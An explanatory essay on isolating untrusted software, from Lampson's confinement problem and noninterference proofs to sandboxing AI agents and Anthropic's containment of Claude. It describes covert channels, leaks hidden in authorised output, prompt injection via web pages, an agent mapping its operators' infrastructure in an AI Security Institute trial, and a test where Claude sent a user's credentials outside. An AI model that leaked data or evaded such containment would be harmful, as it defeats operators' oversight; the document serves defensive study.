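# Airtight containment and practical safety: what security engineering can promise when it isolates dangerous software

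## What it means to isolate a program

In computer security, containment means keeping a program's effects and communications within limits that its operators have set. Operators contain programs that they need to run but do not trust, such as an e-mail attachment that may carry a virus, a plug-in from an unknown supplier, or code that an AI system has just written. Butler Lampson (2015), in *Perspectives on Security*, traced the problem of containment to the timesharing systems of the early 1960s. Before then, a user brought data to the computer, had sole control of the machine, and took everything away at the end. Once many people used one machine at the same time, each wanted a private computer but also wanted to share data, programs and equipment with the others.

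An engineer who calls an untrusted program "isolated" may mean either that nothing gets out except by the routes the operators authorised, which is airtight containment, or that little enough gets out, and rarely enough, for the purpose at hand. The standard vocabulary doesn't specify which. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which an untrusted program runs with limited access to files, network and other programs. *Sandbox*, a glossary page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects the official American definitions of the word, and they are based on which resources the program may reach. None of them covers what the program may send out through a resource it has permission to use.

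### The tools, and what each one still shares

Lampson's 2015 lecture pairs each isolation mechanism with its host, which is whatever does the isolating. Anyone who relies on the isolation has to trust the host, because the program inside still depends on it. The usual tools can be ranked roughly by how little they leave shared.

A restricted process is the lowest level of isolation. The operating system already keeps programs out of one another's memory, and an operator can also deny a program access to particular files or the network. The program still sends every request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware for all programs. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, judged the older and simpler restrictions of this kind weak. Their tool has the kernel enforce finer rules and adds about five milliseconds to a program's start time.

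A container, the next step up, gives a program its own view of files, network and neighbouring programs, but all containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug in one container is, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts it, a bug in all of them. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products on one Linux machine and found that the container product exposed the host's own kernel, down to the version number. Until someone patches the host, a program inside the container can therefore trigger any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can. gVisor avoids some of this exposure by placing a substitute kernel, itself an ordinary program, between the sandbox and the real kernel, though this slows the program somewhat.

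A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, including its own kernel. It shares the physical machine and the hypervisor, the program that does the simulating, with its neighbours. Hostile code must get through the hypervisor to reach the host. Cloud companies run strangers' code in stripped-down virtual machines called microVMs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov gave all five products the same light workload and counted the distinct kinds of request that reached the host's kernel. The three microVM products made between 5 and 22, gVisor made 33 and the container made 57.

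The ladder is only rough, though. The same study checked fourteen kernel features, each tied to a known family of flaws, and counted how many were still reachable from inside. Five were reachable in gVisor, 7 in the best microVM product and 11 in the container, but 12 in the worst microVM product. Being able to reach a feature does not by itself let a program escape, and the two researchers decline to combine their measures into one ranking. Still, the name of the tool is a poor guide to how strong a particular installation is.

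Separate hardware removes the shared processor and memory, but the network remains, so the isolation is only as good as the limits on network traffic. An air gap removes every network connection between the system and the outside. Lampson's table lists the host of an air gap as "physics". He still includes a leak, called Tempest, which he dates to about 1955. Electronic equipment gives off signals that a nearby listener may be able to read.

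### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, is the classic statement of what isolation would have to achieve. Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on confidential data. The customer can already stop the service from reading anything it was not given, a problem Lampson thought engineers understood well enough. The service can still harm the customer in two ways. It may do its job badly, which at least leaves the customer with the bad results as evidence, or it may leak the data to the service's owner, generally without leaving any sign. Confinement means preventing the leak. Lampson required a method that works for any program. The program may stop functioning once confined, but it must be unable to leak.

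To show how much this asks, he listed the ways out that he could think of, numbering them from zero:

0. A service with a memory can keep the data until its owner next calls, and return it then.
1. It can write the data into a permanent file belonging to its owner.
2. It can put the data in a temporary file, which the owner reads before the file disappears.
3. It can send a message through the system's ordinary facility for messages between programs.
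4. It can encode the data in the bill, of which the owner must get a copy.
5. It can signal through the locks that stop two programs from using a file at once, even when it has permission only to read.
6. It can vary how heavily it loads the machine, while another program observes the changes in speed.

Lampson sorted these into three kinds. The bill is a legitimate channel, which exists to carry information out. The load on the machine is a covert channel, which is not meant to carry information. All the others use storage that the operating system maintains.

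Lampson's rules start from the requirement that a confined program have no memory from one call to the next, which rules out item zero. One further rule is then sufficient. Under *total isolation*, a confined program makes no calls on any other program, where a call is any transfer of control that the program causes. Lampson dismissed this as "quite impractical". A program calls on the operating system whenever it opens a file, reads from a disk or asks for more memory, and the file locks show that even a harmless-looking call can leak. Forbidding these requests would not be enough, because the operating system also steps in unasked to divide processor time among programs or move memory to disk. These interventions count as calls too, since the program's behaviour affects how often they happen, and a program that caused none of them could do very little.

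So he replaced the rule with a weaker one, *transitivity*: if a confined program calls another that the customer does not trust, the customer must confine that one too. The chain ends at the operating system, which nobody can confine and which the customer must therefore trust. For the operating system to deserve that trust, Lampson required its designers to list every channel through which it could leak and block each one. He doubted that there is a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. He still argued that a trustworthy operating system is possible, but only by assuming that his own examples were a complete enough list. A long literature examines whether engineers can close or at least narrow such channels.

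Security engineers now call the end of Lampson's chain the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. The boundary is the set of mechanisms that separates what a program may reach from what it may not. What the trusted computing base includes depends on what the operators want to enforce. Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* gives the example of an office whose machines may browse the web but do nothing else on the internet. There the trusted computing base is just the firewall. If the office also forbids running downloaded software, the trusted computing base includes the browser's code and settings too. *Kairos* (2026) describes a design for confining AI agents (programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions), and its guarantees depend on more assumptions. The monitored channels must be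 the only channels, the company supplying the model must not collude with the attacker, and the host and the monitor must be correct.

### The output is a way out

The bill in Lampson's list is more troublesome than the covert channels, because the service is supposed to send it out. His remedy, *masking*, is to let the customer determine what goes into such a channel. The owner publishes a price list, the customer works out the bill, and the service may refuse the job, much as a supplier may refuse a purchase order. Masking works for the bill because the customer can calculate it, but it cannot work for the result of the service, since a customer who could calculate that would not need the service.

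In the 1973 setting this did no harm, because the result went back to the customer, who already knew the secret. It matters once the result goes further or somebody acts on it, and people run programs for their results. In a later essay, Lampson ranks isolation as the strongest of five defensive strategies but calls it impractical for all but a few applications. He says of hostile code that "you can't just isolate it, because you want it to work for you".

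One response is to make the output small. Lampson thought that a suitable form of bill could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, objects that a small leak can still do a lot of harm. Whether a person has a certain diagnosis is one bit, and leaking it may do most of the damage that leaking the full medical record would do. Nothing leads an ordinary program to choose the damaging bit over some random fragment. A program that can reason about its recipient, and that shares with the recipient an understanding of which fact matters, can use a narrow channel to send exactly that fact. The argument is theoretical, with no experiment behind it, and Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that a narrow channel does protect the customer when the harm is spread over many bits. But the argument does mean that whether a leak is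 small enough depends on its consequences, which a count of bits will not always show.

### Three things to state

The word "isolated" is incomplete until its user has answered three questions.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which describes a sandbox for AI agents that write software, distinguishes the sandbox's boundary with the host computer from its boundary with every other machine. The host boundary protects the owner's own files and system. The outer boundary protects the data inside the sandbox from theft, and protects strangers from attack by the program. A strong virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the host well but has almost no outer boundary. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses three headings: the tools a model may use, the host, and the network. Information can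 also cross inwards. In a separate trial, AISI blocked an agent's access to outside networks, apart from internal relays to language models, and asked it to find out what it could about its surroundings. From traces such as the names in network settings and security certificates, it identified the institute, the full name of the person running it and part of the institute's cloud infrastructure. Nothing escaped, but the agent learned much more about its surroundings than its operators had intended.

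A threat model states what is protected, from whom, and what the adversary is assumed to be able to do. Prasakis assumes that the agent is hostile, for whatever reason, and fully controls everything inside the sandbox. AISI's main concern at present is accidental damage, and it treats deliberate escape attempts as a further case that needs stronger isolation. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume an operator who distrusts the code but trusts the machinery. They exclude attacks by other customers on the same machine, leaks through the processor's low-level behaviour, and active exploitation of unpublished bugs. They note that an operator with a different threat model needs different evidence.

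Assurance is the evidence that a protective mechanism does what its makers claim. Working correctly in normal use is weak evidence because, as Lampson explained in the later essay, a system then enters very few of its possible states, and an attacker looks for the others. The absence of known flaws can also mislead. One microVM engine in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison has no published vulnerabilities, but they class it as unmeasured because it also has no public programme of automated testing with malformed inputs and no academic study. The strongest evidence is a mathematical proof that a mechanism meets its specification, and the case for airtight isolation rests mainly on such proofs. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) recommends that every description of a sandbox include its residual risk, meaning whatever crosses the boundary outwards despite the controls. An operator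 who claims airtight containment is claiming that there is no residual risk.

### A translator of confidential documents

Suppose a law firm buys a program to translate confidential documents. The firm runs it in a virtual machine with no network connection, on a rented computer shared with other customers. The program reads a client's whole file to keep names and technical terms consistent, then translates one letter, which the firm sends to the other side in a dispute. Afterwards the firm erases the virtual machine. Is the program isolated?

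| What the firm guards against | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes: the program crashes or destroys files | Contained | It can damage only the copies inside the virtual machine. |
| A supplier who wrote the program to send documents home, or to store them for later | Contained, if the hypervisor and host work correctly | It has no network and no lasting memory. |
| A supplier in league with another customer on the same computer | Doubtful | The program can vary its load, and the neighbour can observe the effect. |
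| A supplier in league with the recipient of the letter | Not contained | A choice between two equally good words can carry a fact from elsewhere in the file. |

The installation is the same in every row. It is more than the firm needs to guard against mistakes, for which a restricted process working on copies would have been enough. A computer of its own would help protect the firm against the prying neighbour. Stronger isolation, even an air gap, would not stop the program from leaking information to the recipient, because the letter leaves by the authorised route, and a single word in it might be enough to reveal whether the client would settle for less. Giving the program less information would help. If it receives only the letter, it cannot pass on anything from the rest of the file, but the firm loses the consistent terminology for which it supplied the file.

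### Keeping a program in and keeping thieves out

Lampson began the 1973 note by observing that designers of protection systems mostly concern themselves with unauthorised access, which is a different problem from confinement. The defence against a thief, who has no right to the data, is to refuse entry, but a confined program already holds the data by permission, so the defence has to govern what the program does with it. Passwords and encrypted disks protect well against the thief but not against the translator, which has to read the text in order to translate it. Even perfect confinement of the translator would not stop a thief from stealing the firm's file.

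Keeping intruders out and keeping a program contained are easy to confuse because they often use the same equipment. A firewall can block intruders and also block a program's outgoing messages, but it needs different rules for each, and a test of one is no evidence about the other. A data centre's excellent record against break-ins is little evidence of whether it could contain a hostile program that its owners had installed.

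The aims overlap when containing a program includes controlling what comes in. Prasakis describes the threat at the outer boundary as running in both directions, because a program may turn hostile through something it reads. For example, an AI agent that fetches a web page may follow instructions that a stranger planted there.

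## The case for airtight isolation

Defenders of airtight containment as a goal argue that "nothing gets out" can be defined exactly, and that engineers can prove a particular system meets that definition under stated assumptions. Researchers worked out the main ideas between 1972 and 1982, largely for military computers whose users had different security clearances.

### A checkpoint for every request

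In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with and without clearance to see secrets to work on the same computer at the same time. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on how to make this safe. The panel worried most about a malicious user who is allowed to log in and write programs, and who writes one that takes over the system. Commercial computers offered little defence against this because their designers had expected only accidents.

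"Tiger teams" of testers were already trying to break into such computers, and every known team had succeeded. Anderson still thought little of the method, because a team could find a flaw by getting in, but if it failed, it still wouldn't know whether the system was secure.

His alternative was the *reference monitor*, a checkpoint between programs and everything they might use. Whenever a program tries to reach a file, a device or another program, the monitor looks up the attempt in a table. The rows of the table are users and programs, the columns are the things they might reach, and each cell lists the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

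1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It checks every request, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

An inspector can check a real system against these requirements, which is hard to do with a general demand for security. Anderson checked GCOS III, an operating system of the time, and found that it failed. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended that check for most of the operating system's work, including work done at a user's request. By the second requirement, the whole operating system therefore counted as part of the checkpoint. The operating system contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams of testers had already broken in.

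Anderson also listed the assumptions a reference monitor depends on: the system has identified its users correctly, guards and locks protect the equipment, nobody is tapping the lines, and the hardware works.

### Separate machines inside one machine

Such a monitor controls who may access which file, but Lampson's examples of file locks and machine load show that a program can leak a secret without accessing anything forbidden. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) made this criticism of kernels that protect the places where information is stored rather than the information itself.

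He also disliked the usual remedy, a kernel that enforced one information-flow rule across the whole system. The military rule let information move from lower to higher classifications but never down. A printing program with the highest clearance could therefore read everybody's files, but it could not delete a low-ranking user's file after printing it, because deleting a file changes something at a lower level. Designers exempted the printing program from the rule, and they ended up exempting many others. Nobody had specified exactly what had to be proved about these programs.

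Rushby started from a set of separate computers. If each component of a system has its own box and only a few cables link the boxes, anyone can see which components can communicate. His main example was a device that encrypts messages before sending them over a network. A "red" component handles the readable messages, a "black" component deals with the network, and an encryption unit connects the two. Addresses have to travel unencrypted, so they bypass the encryption unit, and a small program called the censor inspects whatever uses the bypass. The software in the red component is too complicated to verify, but that matters much less when its only routes to the network are through the encryption unit and the censor. Rushby thought a fairly simple censor could reduce leaks to an acceptable level, though he did not claim it would stop all of them.

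A *separation kernel* recreates this arrangement inside one computer. To each component, the shared machine must be indistinguishable from a private machine with the permitted cables attached. The kernel doesn't have to track clearances or secrets, so it can be very small. The working example came from a British government laboratory, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, and took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Its builders kept it small by giving each component a fixed area of memory and letting it run until it gave up the processor on its own. They also banned devices that write directly into memory, because such devices bypass the memory protection.

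To verify a kernel like this, Rushby defined each component's view of the machine as everything about the machine's state that the component could detect. When the machine carries out an operation for red, red's view must change exactly as it would on a private machine, and black's view must not change. Four further conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation.

These conditions establish complete separation, but a useful system also needs some permitted communication channels. Rushby proposed to "cut" these channels on paper. Where two components communicate through a shared piece of memory, the engineer replaces it with two unconnected pieces and then proves that the components are isolated. If the proof succeeds, the shared piece was their only link. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) reported that later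 work had found a subtle flaw that made this argument unsound, although the method for proving complete separation had held up under close scrutiny with minor corrections.

### What a low observer can see

Both of these ideas describe mechanisms. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined the result a mechanism is supposed to achieve, called *noninterference*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. The two sides are usually called "high" and "low", after the levels of military secrecy. In containment, the confined program is high and everybody outside is low.

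To make this exact, treat the system as a machine that receives a sequence of inputs, *w*, some from high and some from low. Let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with all the high inputs deleted and the rest left in order. Let view(*w*) be the output that low sees after the machine has processed *w*. The system satisfies noninterference if

view(*w*) = view(purge(*w*)), for every possible sequence *w*.

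So low always sees what it would have seen if high had done nothing. The formula doesn't mention files or permissions, so it also covers leaks through things nobody thought could store information. And because it applies to every sequence, it covers both accidental leaks and cleverly planned ones.

A toy system with two counters, one for high and one for low, satisfies the definition. Both counters start at zero. Each user can add one to their own counter, and low can read the low counter. Suppose high adds one, low adds one, high adds one twice more, and low adds one again. Low then reads 2. If we delete high's three inputs and run the machine again, low still reads 2. This example covers only one run, but the same is true of every run, because low's counter always equals the number of additions low has made, and deleting high's inputs doesn't change that number.

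Now suppose that the designer saves memory by giving both users the same counter.

| System | Low reads, after all five additions | Low reads, with high's additions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Separate counters | 2 | 2 |
| One shared counter | 5 | 2 |

The second row alone shows that the shared system fails. Low knows that it made two additions, so it subtracts them and learns that high made three. High can send any whole number this way, and any message if the two agree on a code. Real systems contain counters like this one. For example, if a printer numbers everyone's jobs in a single series, each user can work out from the gaps how many jobs the others have sent. A reference monitor would allow this, because every user has permission to print. Giving each user a separate series fixes the leak.

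Larger systems have far too many sequences to compare one by one, so verifiers use an *unwinding theorem*, which replaces the comparison with conditions on single steps. Rushby's 1992 version has three conditions. If two states of the machine look the same to low, low must get the same output from both. If two states look the same to low, they must still look the same after both receive the same input. And a high input must never change how the state looks to low. The system with two counters meets all three conditions, but the shared counter breaks the last one because each addition by high changes the number that low can read.

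Noninterference is too strict for most useful programs, because any authorised output from high to low violates it. In the encryption device, red has to influence black. Rushby's 1992 report therefore deals with a weaker property, under which red may affect black only if the encryption unit or the bypass acts in between. Earlier work on similar properties contained errors, which came to light because the claims were precise enough to refute. Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 definition was wrong, and they revised it in a second paper. Haigh and Young later found a satisfactory definition, but Rushby argued that the theorem they built on it was incorrect, and he had a computer check his own.

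Even the corrected definition specifies only the route information may take. As Rushby points out, what the encryption unit and the bypass must do with the information passing through them is a separate problem. For the law firm's translator, a proof of this kind could show that nothing leaves except in the letter, but not that the letter's wording is free of hidden information.

### A kernel with a proof

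The best-known proof about a real system concerns seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. *seL4*, its developers' article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports a computer-checked proof that the C code behaves as an abstract specification requires. The original proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. It covered 7,500 lines of C, so each line of code needed about 27 lines of proof. Designing, documenting, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including a good deal of work on new research and tools.

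Proving that the code matches its specification rules out whole classes of ordinary bugs. The seL4 project lists buffer overflows among them, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. But a kernel could match its specification and still leak information if the specification allowed it. The developers therefore also proved that the specification implies strong security properties, including confidentiality. According to the seL4 project, the confidentiality proof covers every storage channel inside the kernel. A shared counter in the kernel's memory would be one such channel.

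The proofs rest on several assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these among others:

- The hardware works as its makers advertise.
- The assembly code correctly manages the processor's caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) and its table of memory addresses.
- The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel correctly and leaves it in a consistent initial state.

The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels, through which a program signals by how long things take. The project warns that not every property holds on every type of processor or in every configuration, so an operator who wants to rely on the proofs has to check that they apply to the machine being used.

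The proofs apply to the kernel and don't show whether its settings are wise. If the operator gives a hostile program access to the network, even a perfect kernel will allow that access.

### Every action an AI could choose

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, applied similar methods to AI agents. An agent's language model only produces text. An ordinary program, the agent framework, turns that text into actions such as opening files or sending messages. Nobody knows how to prove that a language model will behave well, but the framework is conventional software, so their proof is about the framework and assumes nothing about the model. It represents the model as a procedure with no contents, which may return any action the interface allows at any step. A much more capable or more hostile model would still be limited to the same set of actions, so the proof covers it too.

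They tried this on PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework, through an interface that offers four kinds of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only in one designated folder and use only the tools on an approved list, and it requires the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps.

The proof has two stages, both checked by Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The first shows that an abstract model of the framework obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. The second shows that a detailed model follows the abstract one, because the two begin in matching states and each step of the detailed model corresponds to a step of the abstract model that responds to the same action. The detailed model therefore obeys the policy too. Whatever the agent attempts, the framework produces only permitted effects, and forbidden attempts have no effect. As far as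 Moon and Varshney know, this is the first proof of its kind for an agent framework.

Language models wrote the specifications and the proofs, and Dafny needed between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check each part. That is far less than 25 person-years, though PocketFlow is also much simpler than a kernel. The experiment also showed how such a proof can go wrong. Moon and Varshney normally hid the framework's code from the language model while it wrote the safety rule, so that the model could not just describe what the code already did. For comparison, they repeated the work with the code visible. In one of these runs, the template for the rule did not fit the agent, and the language model left the relevant field empty. The rule was true only because it applied to nothing, and it left the behaviour it was meant to govern unguarded, but it still passed three quality checks and the final proof.

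Even with a sound rule, Moon and Varshney want a sandbox under the framework to limit the damage if something gets around it. Their guarantee depends on what they call *effect exclusivity*, the condition that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the verified interface. A bug in the Python software that runs the framework, in the operating system or in the hardware could open another way out, and the proof doesn't cover any of these. They mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade.

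The guarantee is more useful when the interface allows fewer actions. If the interface includes a general command line, which agents that write software usually need, it permits almost anything and the proof adds very little. The policy for PocketFlow is also closer to Anderson's reference monitor than to noninterference, because it limits which tools the agent may use but not what information the agent puts into a permitted request.

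### When one escape is too many

Proofs take a lot of work and an ordinary sandbox seldom fails, so whether a proof is worth the effort depends largely on whether the operators could undo an escape. If an escaped program crashes a server, they can restore the data, repair the hole and carry on, so they care about how often this happens on average. But nobody can recall a secret once a stranger has copied it. Moon and Varshney's examples of the most serious failures include irreversible payments and the theft of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

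When the harm from an escape would be permanent, operators need to know the chance of even one escape over the whole life of the system. If each run has an independent chance *p* of an escape, the chance of at least one escape in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one in a million per run, the chance over a million runs is about 63 per cent, and an operator with many agents may complete that many runs quickly.

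That calculation assumes that escapes happen by chance, but Anderson's malicious user searches for gaps. Suppose the designer of the toy system with two counters gives high two commands and hides a fault that leaks high's counter to low only after high enters one particular sequence of thirty commands. There are over a billion sequences of that length, so testers who tried a million at random would have about one chance in a thousand of finding the fault, and would probably report no faults. The designer knows the sequence and could trigger the leak in one run. Anderson's report warns of hidden entrances of this sort, which it calls trap doors. Noninterference rules them out because its formula covers every sequence of commands.

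Proofs can be wrong too, but the risk that a proof is wrong need not grow with the number of runs. Suppose engineers estimate a one per cent chance that at least one of a proof's assumptions is false. If all the assumptions are true, no run allows an escape, so the total chance of an escape is at most one per cent, however many runs there are. This reasoning applies to assumptions whose truth doesn't change over time, such as the correctness of the start-up code, but not to assumptions about hardware, which can develop a fault at any time.

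Even a one per cent chance of a sufficiently terrible harm may be too much. The argument from irreversibility therefore gives a reason to value airtight containment, though it doesn't establish that such containment is achievable.

### A proof about a model

The main objection is that a proof covers a mathematical model, not the machine the program runs on. The model of the two counters, for instance, leaves out timing. If low's readings took longer whenever high was busy, low could learn something about high, and the proof would still be valid. The objection also applies to the empty rule in Moon and Varshney's experiment, where every formal check succeeded but the agent was still unguarded.

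Supporters of proof mostly accept the premise. Trustworthy Systems write that information-flow proofs in general "can never be absolute". Goguen and Meseguer describe four steps: find out what security a community needs, express those needs formally, model the system, and verify that the model satisfies them. Only the last step is purely mathematical. They were arguing against the view, which they attributed to DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, that the social process of scrutiny could be enough on its own. They thought that people have to do the earlier steps well before a proof can be useful, but that a proof then adds something scrutiny cannot.

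A proof leaves users with far fewer things to trust, and with a list of them. Users of GCOS III had to trust a few hundred thousand instructions, and a fault in almost any of them might have let a program out. Users of seL4 have to trust the start-up code, the assembly code and the hardware, and they know that a fault would have to be there. The unproved code is small enough that the developers have reviewed it by hand. The list can also get shorter. The first seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, which translates the C code into machine instructions, was correct. The developers can now check the translated code itself, at moderate compiler settings, so users no longer need to trust the compiler. Moon and Varshney's list is just as useful to an investigator. If an agent did something that its operators wanted to prevent, and the proof had gone through, then either the action bypassed the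 interface or the policy did not match what the operators meant.

This is a good reply where the remaining assumptions concern a small amount of software. It is weaker for hardware, because the single assumption that "the hardware works as advertised" covers an entire processor, which few buyers can inspect. The list of assumptions also cannot include a channel that nobody has thought of. An operator who claims airtight containment based on the seL4 proofs is therefore also claiming that the processor, the start-up code and the settings are correct, and that nobody who matters can learn anything from the timing.

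## The case for limiting damage instead

A proof depends on assumptions, any of which may be false. Many security engineers therefore expect some barrier to fail eventually, and put much of their effort into limiting what a program could do afterwards.

### Principles for systems with flaws

The classic statement of this approach is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They pointed out that a secure system has to prevent every unauthorised act, and that nobody can prove it does so without showing that they have anticipated every possible threat. Since "no one knows how to build a system without flaws", they recommended eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

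*Least privilege* does most to make containment failures less serious. Every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. A law firm applies this principle when it gives its translator one letter instead of the client's whole file.

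*Fail-safe defaults* means a system refuses access unless somebody has explicitly allowed it. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this approach because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If an operator keeps a list of permitted files and forgets one, the program stops working and somebody complains. If the list instead names forbidden files, the program can read any file the operator forgot to include, and in normal use nobody notices.

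*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design small and simple enough for people to inspect every line, as Anderson wanted for his reference monitor. People who try to prove barriers sound and people who expect them to fail both recommend this.

Saltzer and Schroeder added two principles from the protection of buildings and safes. The first, *work factor*, is to compare the resources needed to get past a barrier with those the attacker has. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords. That may be enough against somebody typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second will get through them all in under half a second. The second, *compromise recording*, is to make sure that a breach leaves a trace, even if nothing prevents the breach. A thief can easily break into a flimsy filing cabinet that has an unbreakable padlock, but the owner will see the damage.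 An army that knows the enemy has its battle plan can draw up another.

Both principles are based on the assumption that barriers fail, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principles applied "only imperfectly" to computers. An attacker usually gets in by finding a mistake in the code, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. A clever intruder can also erase the record of the intrusion. Most analysts and developers have since accepted both principles, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*. But work factor is still hard to estimate, so operators seldom know how likely a breach is.

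### Chance times harm

Engineers can compare a stronger barrier with a smaller set of privileges by working out the expected loss, which is the average loss to plan for over some period:

expected loss = *p* × *H*

Here *p* is the chance that the barrier fails during the period, and *H* is the harm that the program can then do. A program's *blast radius* is the most damage it could do with the access it has if everything else went wrong. Using the blast radius for *H* gives a cautious figure, because many escapes would do less damage than that.

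Suppose a company runs an AI agent that writes software in a sandbox with no network connection. The engineers put the chance of an escape at 2 per cent a year. An escaped agent could wreck the computer it runs on, which would cost $100,000 to repair. The sandbox also contains a password for the customer database, which is on another machine. The agent can't use the password from inside the sandbox, but if it got out it could copy the database, which would cost the company another $4.9 million. The engineers have time either to strengthen the sandbox, which would halve the chance of an escape, or to remove the password.

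| Arrangement | Chance of escape per year | Harm then reachable | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first built | 2% | $5,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Stronger sandbox | 1% | $5,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Password removed | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Both | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 |

Removing the password cuts the expected loss by 98 per cent. To do as well with the sandbox alone, the engineers would have to make an escape fifty times less likely. In general, removing an item that accounts for more than half of the reachable harm reduces the expected loss more than halving the chance of escape does.

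The order of the figures in the last column doesn't depend on the chance being 2 per cent. If it were 10 per cent, they would all be five times larger. This matters because the engineers have little evidence about *p*, but they can get a fair idea of *H* by listing what the sandbox contains and what each item gives access to.

The example assumes that the engineers move the password somewhere an escaped agent couldn't find it. If they moved it to another folder on the same computer, an escape would still expose the database. The example also assumes that the agent can do its work without the password. If the agent needs customer data, the company might give it a password that opens only a small part of the database, but the saving would be smaller.

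The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) uses a conceptual model to argue that an attacker needs only one path that works, while the defender has to worry about all of them. This is also a general reason to expect a breach eventually. The same industry body illustrates the danger of excess privileges with the 2019 breach at the American bank Capital One, where an attacker got in through a misconfigured firewall. It says the program behind the firewall had far broader permissions than its job required, so the attacker could reach 100 million customer records, and the breach cost the bank over $300 million. With narrower permissions, the same firewall error would have led to a much smaller incident.

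### Anthropic's three products

In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic described how it applies this reasoning to its Claude models. *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The company thinks that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the potential damage grows as agents become more capable and gain more access. A year earlier, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service. By May 2026 such access was routine, because it made the company's developers more productive. Anthropic argues that the benefits are now a strong reason to use agents, provided that engineers can limit the damage a failure could do. It sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but much of its account is about its own mistakes.

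Anthropic defends three components:

- The environment in which the agent runs, using sandboxes, virtual machines and limits on files and network traffic.
- The model itself, using training, instructions and classifiers, which are programs that try to recognise harmful requests or actions.
- The outside content that the agent reads, such as web pages, plug-ins and the results of connected tools.

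Only the environment sets a hard limit on what Claude can do. Defences in the model affect what Claude tends to do, and in Anthropic's tests they stop most attacks but not all. If a password never enters the sandbox, it can't leak from there, whether the threat is a careless user, a model that takes an unexpected route to its goal, or an outside attacker. Engineers don't have to guess which one they will face.

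Anthropic first relied on users to limit Claude Code, an agent that writes software on the user's own computer. Claude could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93 per cent of these requests, and Anthropic reports that they paid less attention to each request the more of them they saw. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of what such an agent tries to do is probably harmless.

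The company then added a sandbox in which Claude can change files in the project folder without asking but has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84 per cent. Having fewer requests also serves another of the 1975 principles, *psychological acceptability*, which holds that people will use protection correctly only if it is easy to use. The 84 per cent measures only interruptions, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for the harm the sandbox prevented.

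The sandbox doesn't protect against anything that happens before it takes effect. Outsiders reported three flaws that let Claude Code act on material in a project folder before asking the user whether to trust that folder. A stranger who had prepared the folder could therefore run code on the user's machine. Anthropic responded by making Claude Code ignore such material until the user agrees to trust the folder. Saltzer and Schroeder had already covered this case with *complete mediation*, the rule that a system must check every access. They said the rule applies during startup, recovery and shutdown as well as normal operation.

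In February 2026 Anthropic tested an attack that fools the user. A researcher e-mailed an employee instructions to paste into Claude Code, and the employee ran them. They looked like a routine task, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. When the testers ran the same instructions 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The model's defences are meant to catch actions the user didn't ask for, but this request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the leak, by blocking the outgoing message or by keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't read them. The reasoning is sound, since neither measure depends on anyone recognising the trick, but Anthropic doesn't report repeating the test with those limits in place.

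Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, has a stricter boundary. Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork's users to know how to judge commands, so it originally put the whole agent in a virtual machine that could access only a folder chosen by the user and a settings folder. The chosen folder can be read-only, or Claude can be allowed to change files but not delete them. A misbehaving Claude could still damage the folder's contents, but it shouldn't be able to reach anything else until the user connects other services. Anthropic later moved the part of the agent that decides what to do out of the virtual machine, because Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The code that the agent runs stays inside, and Anthropic judged that the move had a minimal effect on security.

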